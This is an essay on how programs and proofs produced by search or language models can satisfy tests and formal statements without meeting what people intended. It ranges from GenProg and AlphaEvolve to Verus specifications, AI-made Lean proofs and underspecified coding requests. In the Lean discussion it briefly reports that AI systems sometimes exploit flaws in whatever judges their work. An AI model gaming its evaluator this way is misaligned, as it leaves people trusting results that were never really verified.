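
Deciding whether a patch is correct takes judgement, so *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), by Smith, Barr and colleagues, used a more mechanical measure. Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's creators, was a co-author. The researchers collected 998 faulty programs that students had written for six introductory-course assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and a tool generated most of the other from a correct solution. They gave GenProg the instructor's tests, then ran the programs it repaired on the other set.

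GenProg found patches for about 60% of the 778 programs that failed some but not all of the instructor's tests. By definition, every patch passed all the tests GenProg had used, and the median patch passed 75% of the others. Patches did better when GenProg had more of the instructor's tests. They did much worse when GenProg used the generated tests and the researchers judged the patches by the instructor's tests, so who writes the tests seems to matter as well as how many there are.

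The results were least encouraging for programs that already passed most of their tests. A repair to one of these was about as likely to break something as to fix something. Companies would most want automatic repair for such programs, since software in use usually passes most of its tests.

Smith, Barr and colleagues also looked at how the students had repaired their own programs. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, but not the tests themselves. Their final versions also failed some of the generated tests, and GenProg did no worse than the students. So people can also fit a program to its tests. But these students were beginners working on programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison doesn't tell us much about professionals.

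### The replies

GenProg's creators accepted much of this. They thank Qi and colleagues on the web page for their benchmark, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, and agree that some of the test suites are inadequate for strong claims about correctness, with libtiff's "particularly weak". They explain that they relied on the original developers' tests because they lacked the knowledge to capture what those developers had intended. In 2019 they gave a talk about the lessons of their work, titled *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*.

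Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also defended it in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, arguing that researchers now set too strict a standard when they compare each patch with the developers' own. They describe a patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, that removed a faulty loop and so limited certain codes to 127. The developers' patch had no such limit, but OpenLDAP uses only 30 codes, so the two behave identically in practice. This is a reasonable objection to judging patches by their resemblance to human ones, but it applies less to Qi and colleagues, who wrote a test that each of GenProg's plausible but incorrect patches failed.

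Their better argument is that the right standard depends on how people use the patch. In one experiment, GenProg closed a security hole in a web server by disabling a function that replaces single characters in text. The researchers replayed 12,000 earlier requests, and the share that got a different response was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If an attack begins when nobody is on duty, the server's owner might gladly lose that function until morning, but the same patch would be unacceptable as a permanent repair. The tests are identical in both cases, so they don't capture this difference.

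GenProg's creators had expected programmers to treat patches as suggestions. The retrospective cites a 2024 study in which correct suggestions helped people fix bugs much more than wrong ones hindered them. Whether such a tool is useful overall still depends on the proportion of suggestions that are correct. Wrong patches can also be informative. *E-APR* reports research on patches that remove code and fit the tests too closely, which found that 95.8% of the cases revealed a problem in the tests. A developer who realizes that such a patch is wrong can see from it which test is missing.

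### Examples or a description?

GenProg starts with a program that mostly works, but other researchers have used genetic programming to write small programs from scratch, and tested it on two standard problem collections, PSB1 and PSB2. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania et al., 2021) compared the published results with those of GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant based on a language model, and found that the two did about equally well. But genetic programming took too long, its programs were often bloated and hard to understand, and it usually needed "a huge amount of expensive hand-labeled training cases".

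A training case is an input paired with its correct output, which someone has to work out. A general search lacks FlashFill's small language and learned ranking, so it depends more on the training cases to rule out unwanted programs.

*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) points out that the comparison was uneven. Copilot received an English description of each task, along with the function's name and inputs, while genetic programming received only the examples. Copilot's model had also learned from 159 gigabytes of public code. The scores were similar, but the two systems require very different work from the user. A paragraph of English could replace the labelled cases because the model had already seen many programs for similar tasks.

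The same paper, subtitled "No Clear Winners", compared a later model, GPT-4o, with PushGP, a genetic programming system. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and today's models are far stronger, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach now solves more problems. In any case, few people would label hundreds of examples for an ordinary programming task they could describe in a sentence.

### Language models that propose, programs that score

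Language models have also revived the evolutionary method. Newer systems have a language model write the variations in place of random edits, and keep the rest of the evolutionary loop. Random edits are a crude way to write programs, although they do less damage than one might expect. According to a 2025 retrospective by Le Goues and colleagues, about 30% of random changes to source code do no harm.

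An early success was Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which evolved programs that construct large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, with coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points are in line. Three points count as in line if the total of each coordinate is divisible by 3. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In higher dimensions, the largest size is often unknown. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch's cap sets beat the best known bounds.

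The fitness function for this problem is short. It runs the candidate program, tests every group of three points in the resulting set, and returns the number of points, or zero if any three are in line. Any set that passes is a valid result, however strange it looks and however the program found it. The function therefore states the whole goal of a mathematician who wants a large cap set, but finding one is still very hard.

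AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applied the idea more widely. Among other things, it improved methods for multiplying matrices and a lower bound on how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner then tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and it rediscovered the best known constructions for most of them and improved several. Their paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), describes a loop in which a language model "mutates" some of the better programs and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results.

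*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how people work with AlphaEvolve, adds that the user writes a description of the problem in ordinary language and supplies a simple program to start from. The user thus states the goal twice, in words and as a score. The description influences what the model proposes, but the score determines which programs survive, so a program that does not fit the description can still survive if it scores well.

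A disagreement of this kind is easy to create by accident. Suppose a mathematician needs a function that is never negative. A computer can't test infinitely many values, so the evaluator might test a thousand. A function that dips below zero between those values would pass, and if the dips otherwise improve its score, the search will tend to produce them. Testing more values would make the loopholes smaller but wouldn't remove them. To close them, someone has to find a way to prove that the function is never negative and build it into the evaluator. Cap sets avoid the problem because there are finitely many groups of three to check.

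*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent "many months" discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw some results. In 1992, Rich and Waters had predicted the same for ordinary software. The researchers responded by building an interface to help people set up experiments and watch their progress. This should make flawed scoring easier to notice, but an expert still has to recognize that a result is invalid.

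Engineering problems need more elaborate evaluators. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) concerns software that computes with encrypted data on Google's AI chips. The system compiles and scores each new program, and returns only the best correct ones to the pool. Speed is easy to measure and gives plenty of partial credit, but correctness is harder to measure. If an evaluator like this checks correctness with a limited set of tests, a fast program that fails on other inputs can survive, as GenProg's patches did.

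Open-source systems have since caught up with some of AlphaEvolve's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat the published figures on five of nine benchmark problems, and it did better than two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine when all had the same budget. These comparisons leave out the months that experts spend turning a new problem into an evaluator, because every system starts with an evaluator that somebody has already written. The evolutionary loop works for any problem, but an evaluator for cap sets is useful only for that problem, so the work of writing it benefits fewer people than the work of building a compiler or a query optimizer.

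## Machine-written proofs: is the formal statement the intended one?

A search guided by tests, like GenProg's, can produce a program that works only on the tested inputs. Requiring a proof prevents this, but until recently proofs took too much work for most purposes. The one for seL4 took 11 person-years. Language models have drastically reduced this work. Anthropic reports that a team of its Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new mathematical results, each with a proof that Lean can check. It put the computing cost of all ten at about $2,000, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). But somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one, because a proof establishes nothing beyond the statement it proves.

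### Kleppmann's forecast

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected language models to make proofs cheap enough to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that for most systems the expected cost of bugs had been lower than the cost of the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model can then try again. Kleppmann thought that people would eventually stop looking at the generated code, as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

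He accepted that the difficulty would then move to the specification, and that reading and writing one takes expertise. But he considered writing one "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. He also imagined AI agents translating between formal language and English, and called the possible loss of subtleties "a manageable risk".

In the seL4 project, writing the specification took far less time than the proof, but the team kept revising the specification as they worked on the proof. People who struggle with a proof for years get to know the statement well and find some mistakes in it. If a machine writes the proof overnight, nobody gains that knowledge. A failed proof can still reveal a mistake in the statement, but not every kind of mistake makes a proof fail.

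### Four wrong specifications for one search

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, studied how well language models translate a problem from English into a formal specification. They defined success with sets. Let I be the set of all pairs (x, y) for which the person would accept the output y on the input x, and let S be the set of pairs that the specification accepts. Then:

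- the specification is sound if S ⊆ I, so it accepts nothing the person would reject
- it is complete if I ⊆ S, so it accepts everything the person would accept

A faithful specification is both, so S = I. The same definitions work for the precondition alone if we replace I with dom(I), the set of valid inputs, and S with dom(S), the set of inputs that the precondition allows.

Their example is a program that receives a sorted list and a number k. It must return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is not in the list. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the right answer is 1 if k is 20 and −1 if k is 24. Agarwal and colleagues give four specifications that get this wrong, and each has a different effect on anyone trying to prove a program correct:

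| Faulty requirement | Kind of fault | Case that exposes it | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each number in the list must be larger than the one before | Incomplete precondition | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A program can pass without handling repeated numbers |
| The list may be in any order | Unsound precondition | It accepts the list 3, 2, 3 | Binary search can't pass, but a slower scan of the whole list can |
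| The output must be a position in the list | Incomplete postcondition | It rejects −1 as the answer for 24 | No program can pass |
| The output may be any position of k | Unsound postcondition | It accepts 3 as the answer for 20 | A program can pass although it returns the wrong position |

Binary search checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain k, and repeats with the rest. A carelessly written version stops as soon as it finds k. Given the list above and k = 20, it checks position 2, finds a 20 and returns 2 instead of 1. A verifier would approve this program if the specification allowed any position of k. It would also do so if the specification required each number in the list to be larger than the one before, because k could then occur only once, and that position would be the first.

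The other two faults are easier to notice, because they make an ordinary binary search fail verification and somebody has to find out why. Requiring a proof therefore removes many specifications that demand too much of the program, but it gives no warning about those that demand too little. The weak specifications that Bursuc and colleagues found among their models' successes fit this pattern.

### Running specifications against known mistakes

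The study's benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, contains 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For each problem, a model had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. To grade these specifications, Agarwal and colleagues needed cases that a good specification should reject as well as cases it should accept.

They got many of these from the site's "hacks". After a competitor's program has passed the official tests, another competitor can propose an input designed to break it. The precondition should accept this input if and only if the site accepts it as valid. If the input is valid, the program's output tests the postcondition, which should accept the output if and only if the site judged it correct. With the official tests included, the average problem has 80 valid and 21 invalid inputs, and 78 correct and 55 incorrect outputs.

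A specification in Verus is a logical formula, which a computer can't normally run. The researchers' evaluator therefore uses Verus to try to prove that the formula accepts or rejects a particular case. If Verus can't prove either, the evaluator translates the formula into ordinary code and runs it on that case. This works only if the range is finite, because a phrase such as "for every position in the list" becomes a loop. In 1992 Fuchs recommended running specifications, mainly so that users could see how a system behaved, whereas this evaluator runs them against thousands of mistakes that real programmers made.

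Each model had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. It passed only if its specification handled every case correctly:

| Model | Passed every case | Passed the cases to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 21.5% | 24.8% |

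GPT-5.3-Codex lost almost 19 points on cases it should have rejected. The models could test their drafts on three sample cases before submitting, but all three were cases to accept, so a specification consisting only of the word "true" would have passed. The open models often failed because Verus could not process what they had written.

Some of the faulty specifications left out a guarantee about the input, and others rejected correct answers. One problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor, but a specification for it accepted pairs that had one. A model that wrote a wrong specification could usually still solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had one correct output for each input and that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly. The model solved 153 of them, or 82%, when it wrote an ordinary Python program.

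This comparison somewhat overstates how hard it is to state a problem formally. Models have seen far more Python than Verus, and a precondition has to detect invalid inputs, which a competition program never has to do. Still, it is good evidence that a model that can solve a problem can't always state it formally.

Asking a model to check the specification helped only in part. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones (26%). A different model might have caught more, since a model that misreads a problem while writing the specification may well misread it again while judging. The study also found that for at least 86% of the problems, one model or another wrote a specification that passed every test.

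These scores probably understate what the best models can do now, because the study appeared in May 2026 and stronger models have come out since. But a specification that passes every test may still be wrong, and adding more test cases kept lowering the scores, though by less each time.

The method also relies on work that most users haven't done. Codeforces can classify hacks only because it already has tests for valid inputs and correct answers, which together amount to a specification. Someone who asks for new software has no such specification to compare a formal statement with.

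### Asking the person who wants the program

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research bases a research programme on that missing comparison. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that turning informal wishes into statements a machine can check is now the main obstacle to reliable software, because AI produces plausible code faster than people can review it. A person can test code against a specification, but the specification has nothing to be tested against except the user's intention. Lahiri therefore holds that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". (He uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Agarwal and colleagues. For him, a sound specification is one that never rejects correct behaviour.)

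Lahiri illustrates the problem with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. His postcondition for the second reading requires that a number be in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input.

That postcondition is still too weak. It accepts 1, 1, 3, 4 as the result, because 1 occurs exactly once in the input and nothing prevents the program from returning it twice. A program could therefore add a duplicate and still meet the formal version of "remove duplicates". Lahiri needed the formula only to separate the two readings, which it does, but the slip illustrates his argument well.

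One of his remedies is to ask the user about cases on which the readings differ. TiCoder, a tool from his group, has a language model write several candidate programs and tests, then shows the user tests on which the candidates disagree. Suppose the user asks for the elements that two lists share. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some programs return [2, 2] and others return [2]. If the user rejects [2, 2], the tool discards the programs that keep repeats. Users don't have to read formulas or code.

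In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems, and the tool's developers ran it. TiCoder's questions, like those of Socrates, the multiple-choice tool for synthesis from examples, can only distinguish between interpretations that occur among the candidates.

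Another remedy measures how much a specification rules out. It starts from a few correct pairs of input and output, damages the outputs, and counts how many of the damaged versions the specification rejects. Lahiri reports a case in which GPT-4 had specified the shared-elements problem with two requirements: everything in the result must be in both lists, and the result must not contain repeats. Take the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 again, with the correct result 2, 3, and four ways of damaging it:

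| Damaged result | The two requirements | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2, 2 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected |

The two requirements catch only half of these errors. The corrected specification requires that a number be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Expert reviewers had labelled the original specification "strong", although it has the same flaw as the sorting specification that accepts an empty list. Across the collection, the automatic measure found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. This kind of audit takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to write a program first.

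The score needs interpretation, though. If the damage only swaps the order to 3, 2, even the corrected specification accepts the result. That is a flaw only if the user cares about order, which the measure can't detect. A high score also means little unless the damage resembles mistakes that programs really make.

A third idea is to translate the formal statement back into English, so that the user can compare it with the original request. Kleppmann hoped for something like this, and Lahiri lists explanations in ordinary language among the problems researchers have hardly explored. But the translation may hide the error. A requirement that the output be any position of k could be translated as "the program returns the position of k", which looks right to a user who wanted the first position. The Lean course notes on sorting contained an English mistake of this sort next to correct definitions.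 Back-translation would probably work better with an example that shows the difference, such as the list with three 20s.

### Theorems that fit on one line

Mathematics separates these jobs unusually well. A model finds the proof and Lean checks it, so people mainly have to judge whether the statement is the right one. This is easy for some famous problems. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's researchers wrote this statement in one line of Lean, and wrote no other Lean code or mathematics. The agents wrote the many intermediate statements and checked one another's.

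The intermediate statements matter much less to a reader than the final one. If an agent misstated a lemma, either the lemma would not help prove the theorem or the theorem would follow anyway. A mistake in the final statement would be more serious, but it would go undetected only if the agents could still prove the statement. If somebody left out "positive", the statement would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and the agents could not have proved it. If somebody limited the statement to exponents divisible by 4, it would be true but far too easy to prove, because Fermat himself found an argument that covers those exponents.

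The Riemann hypothesis, about where a particular function equals zero, is another famous problem with a short statement. Levent Alpöge found a proof with Claude in November 2026, and it has 17 million lines. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of people ran the proof through Lean and that volunteer mathematicians certified it within a day. As with seL4, nobody had to read the whole proof.

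Even a short statement depends on definitions that can differ from what a reader expects. Ordinary mathematics leaves division by zero undefined, but Lean's standard library sets 1/0 to 0 for convenience. The statement "there is a real number x for which 1/x = 0" can therefore be proved in Lean by taking x = 0, though a mathematician would call it false. Experienced users know about this convention, but a machine searching for any proof of a badly worded statement may accidentally find one that relies on it.

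Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses how much to trust such proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code had to be withdrawn because of a sign error, which suggests that formal checking is worth having. But Lean had recently had a bug that could make it accept an invalid proof, and AI systems sometimes exploit flaws in whatever judges their work. The post advises that Lean code carries an important signal, but that people need to run some tests on AI-written code first. Nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. With hundreds of theorems arriving together, there are too few people who can compare each formal statement with the claim in the paper.

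A formal statement is sometimes faithful to the official problem but narrower than the problem people have in mind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can, but TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the breakdown happens while a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published version makes a narrower claim than the announcement.

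The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them is enough. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D, which allow an external force, so it meets the official requirement. But it leaves open whether solutions can break down when no external force acts on the fluid, which is the question many readers would take "Navier–Stokes" to mean.

### The Yang–Mills committee

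The statement was much harder to judge for Yang–Mills theory, which describes the fields behind some of the fundamental forces. Physicists have used its quantum version successfully for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced such a proof for the pure theory, which leaves out matter. According to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, the proof divides space-time into tiny cells, describes the fields on this lattice, and shrinks the cells towards zero. Earlier attempts had difficulty with the last step.

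Lean had already checked the proof when OpenAI gave it to a committee of five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. In one of the committee's statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, dated 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal account. Antipov adds that the committee examined the code and its dependencies, because a Lean proof can rest on extra axioms, and an axiom that assumed the result would make the proof worthless.

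In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, and it accepted the result in November after OpenAI's construction passed them.

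Douglas and colleagues did not explain there what the weaker theorem lacked, but a theorem about existence can fall short by being true of a simpler theory than the one intended. One natural way to state that a quantum field theory exists is to list the axioms any such theory should obey and claim that something obeys them. Earlier in the year, Michael Douglas, a member of the committee, had worked on a simpler case with Hoback and other colleagues. Their paper, *Formalization of QFT* (2026), proved in Lean that the free field satisfies one standard list of axioms in four dimensions. A free field has no interactions, unlike Yang–Mills theory. The free field would therefore satisfy a theorem claiming only that some four-dimensional theory obeys those axioms, just as the empty list satisfies a specification that requires only ascending order. A useful test has to connect the construction with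 Yang–Mills theory in particular.

Antipov reports that the committee used OpenAI's own model Astra to study the code, and that its members admitted they did all this without fully understanding the proof. Relying on a model from the same company is a weakness, because GPT-5.3-Codex approved many faulty specifications when it judged its own work. But this problem affects a stronger test much less than it affects an explanation. If the test is another theorem about the construction, Lean can check that theorem's proof, and the experts need to understand only what the theorem states.

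They also had to determine what the result left out. The proof does not establish the mass gap, which is the minimum energy needed to excite the field and the other half of the official prize problem. It also does not show that the limit is unique when the volume of space becomes infinite. Proof checkers do not check attribution, and Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

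The members of this committee were about as close to Lahiri's "user" as mathematicians can be. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had written the description of the prize problem with Edward Witten (Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*). Even so, he and his colleagues could not approve the formal theorem just by reading it.

Their decision to keep the proof private while they checked it was controversial. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) describes weeks of frustration among mathematicians before the committee announced on 9 November that it would publish the proof, with part of it still missing. By contrast, many volunteers checked the Riemann proof in the open. Douglas and colleagues still believed that a short delay was valuable, so that experts could publish a result together with an account of what it does and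 does not establish. But they decided that a group like theirs should not set such a policy by itself. They released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems they knew about.

### From theorems to software

Kleppmann's forecast has held up well on the effort that proofs require. The Yang–Mills case counts against his confidence about translation, since the proof gave no sign of the weakness and it took an expert reading to find it. The case doesn't refute him, because the experts did find the weakness. But the risk was manageable for a theorem that five leading specialists were willing to examine, and hardly any software will receive that much attention.

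Software is in some ways easier to specify than Yang–Mills theory, because a user who can't read a formula can still say whether a function that finds the elements shared by two lists should return a repeated 2 once or twice. But mathematicians have agreed definitions to check a statement against, and a theorem doesn't change once it is stated. Lahiri points out that most programming is changing existing code, so what the programmer intends includes everything that should stay the same. He also doubts that anyone knows what a postcondition for a machine learning pipeline would look like.

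The approach works best where a detailed public description already exists and many people will use the result. 3DGen, another system from Lahiri's group, translates the written standards for network messages into a formal language. A compiler then turns that into provably correct programs for reading the messages. 3DGen has handled 20 formats, including the one that computers use to look up web addresses. Engineers had already argued over the wording of those standards and built working systems from them, whereas most people who ask a machine for a program have only a sentence or two describing what they want.

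## Requests in ordinary language: what language models fill in

Earlier solvers could use only the information people gave them. A Prolog system can't use a fact about a family that is missing from the program, and a synthesizer given a logical formula may return any program that satisfies it. The learned ranking in FlashFill was a small exception. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text and code, so it can complete a vague request with what people usually want in similar cases. A request is underspecified if several behaviours would satisfy it and the person wants only some of them. Almost every request in ordinary language is underspecified, and how much harm this does depends on how well the model fills the gaps.

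### A password reset

Suppose a small company runs a website where clinics keep their appointments and patient notes. The owner gives this request to a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs:

"Let users reset a forgotten password. Email them a link to a page where they can choose a new one."

The request doesn't say that the link works only once. Without that rule, anyone who later finds the email on a shared computer can open the link and take over the account. An experienced programmer would add the rule without being told, and a model can do so for the same reason: a great many existing websites work that way. Other gaps are harder to fill:

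| Missing requirement | How the model could get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The link works once and contains a random code that nobody can guess | By guessing | Most such features have these properties |
| How long the link lasts, and whether a reset logs the user out on other devices | By asking | Both questions have several common answers, and the choice depends on how the company weighs safety against convenience |
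| At some clinics, all the doctors use the receptionist's email address | Only if the owner thinks of mentioning it | Nothing in the request suggests it |

If the owner doesn't mention the shared address, the receptionist can reset any doctor's password and read the patient notes. A model that searched the database and found ten accounts with one address could reply with a question about them, so the boundary between the last two rows depends on what the model has access to.

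Even a correct guess can be ambiguous. "The link works once" could mean that the link stops working after someone opens the page, or only after someone saves a new password. Some companies' mail filters open every link in a message to check it for malware. Under the first reading, such a filter will use up the link before the doctor reads the email. The second reading avoids this problem.

The owner will probably test the feature by asking for a link, choosing a new password and logging in. These steps succeed even if the link still works afterwards. To discover that a rule is missing, the owner would have to open the used link again, and anyone who thinks of doing that has already thought of the requirement.

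### Dijkstra's objection

In the late 1970s the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the idea in a short note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Supporters argued that machines that understood ordinary language would take over more of the work of programming from people. Dijkstra replied that the two sides also have to work to communicate across the interface between them, so a badly chosen interface can give both more to do instead of moving work from one to the other.

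Dijkstra also thought people were wrong to regard formal notation as a burden, because a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, which exclude nonsense that is hard to avoid in ordinary language. He believed that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took genius. He wrote that ordinary language feels natural because we can easily use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He considered it a great improvement when silly mistakes in a program began to produce error messages instead of wrong results. The owner's request leaves out a rule that protects patients' notes, but it produces no error message.

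Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to use as to make. They took decades to make, but for many jobs they are easy to use. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of computer scientists, cites surveys from 2025 in which 83.5% to 90% of software developers used AI. Dijkstra also assumed that people would have to give up formal notation, but today's models write programs in ordinary programming languages, so a compiler can still catch mistakes in the code.

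But no compiler checks the step from the English to the code, and Dijkstra's point about hidden nonsense applies fully there. Burns and colleagues call natural language a "lossy medium", where nuances and unstated constraints disappear without any sign that they are missing. Dijkstra raised a related worry earlier, in a comment on MIRFAC, a 1960s compiler that accepted mathematical notation and plain English. He predicted that a person who understood the problem but not programming would find the words so familiar that they would probably approve the program as soon as they recognized the problem. The clinic site's owner could easily approve the code this way after reading a summary that says "users receive a secure link".

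### How often models guess right

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that nobody has stated. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from published prompts, a model's suggestions and mistakes in models' answers, and at least one of three human reviewers had to consider each one important.

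Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements. Short programs and a language model then checked the answers against all 20, and the model's judgments matched human judgments 95.6% of the time. The researchers counted an unstated requirement as guessed if more than 98% of the answers met it.

| Unstated requirements | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Requirements about format, such as beginning with a summary | 70.7% |
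| Requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather | 22.9% |

Like the weather warning, the single-use link matters only in a particular case, when somebody opens the link twice. But it is a much more common convention, so models should guess it more often. People who write prompts seem to be poor judges of what needs saying, since models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without being told.

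The guesses were also unstable. Whether a model met an unstated requirement depended on what else was in the prompt, and results varied more than twice as much as they did for stated requirements. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts from one version of a model to another, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o in 2024 made it 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim.

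A database company can replace its query optimizer without changing the answer to any query, but an update to a language model may change how it interprets the prompts a product relies on. Stating a requirement in the prompt reduces this risk, but people can only state the requirements they have noticed, and they are least likely to notice the ones that the current version meets by default.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones very probably guess more. Even among the three models the researchers compared, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3. But the researchers had removed overly specific requirements, so the list contained nothing like the shared email address at the clinics. Real requests depend partly on such local facts, which a model does not learn by knowing more about what people usually want.

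### Asking instead of guessing

A model can also ask the user for missing details. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on how conversational systems respond to underspecified questions. Some systems hedge, some refuse and some ask for clarification. In one study it describes, a system that rewrote users' instructions to allow for what was missing got better answers.

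A model must notice that a request leaves something open before it can ask a useful question. Yang and colleagues cite three studies from 2025, including the one by Laban and colleagues, which found that models often struggle to detect ambiguity. A model that fills gaps fluently may be especially likely to miss them, since a request with a ready default looks complete.

TiCoder, the tool from Lahiri's group, avoids the problem by looking for cases where candidate programs behave differently. This would probably work for the link's lifetime, because different programs would set different lifetimes. It would not reveal the shared email address if every program treated each address as belonging to one user.

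Questions also take up the user's time, so asking about everything would be a mistake. Let p be the probability that the model's default is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of answering a question. Asking is worthwhile if

p × L > c

Suppose one owner in five would dislike a reset link that lasts an hour, and changing it later takes five minutes. The expected loss is one minute, about as long as it takes to answer a question, so the model might as well choose. The model should still ask whether a reset should log the user out everywhere, even if the default is rarely wrong, because an intruder who is already logged in could go on reading patient notes after the doctor has changed the password. The difficulty is that p, the chance that the default is wrong, and L, the loss if it is, depend on the user's business, which the user knows better than the model does.

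Researchers and companies differ somewhat on how tools should handle what users leave unstated. Burns and colleagues recommend developing tools that question users to bring out their assumptions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces a test for coding agents, describes an ideal agent that works out the unstated preferences and finishes the job "without repeated corrections or clarifications". The two positions are compatible if the agent asks only occasionally, since one good question at the start can prevent several corrections later.

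### Tests that require what nobody asked for

Most tests of coding agents don't let the agent ask questions. The best known has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a real report of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code at the time, and has to change the code to pass tests it can't see. Those tests come from the change that human programmers originally made.

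OpenAI published this set in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in February 2026, of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The share for all 500 tasks is probably lower, since OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, but these 82 alone make up 16% of the set.

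In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details of the code that the user would not care about. One report was a request for pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of other programs, to show the types of variables. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a working solution with any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One change had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three.

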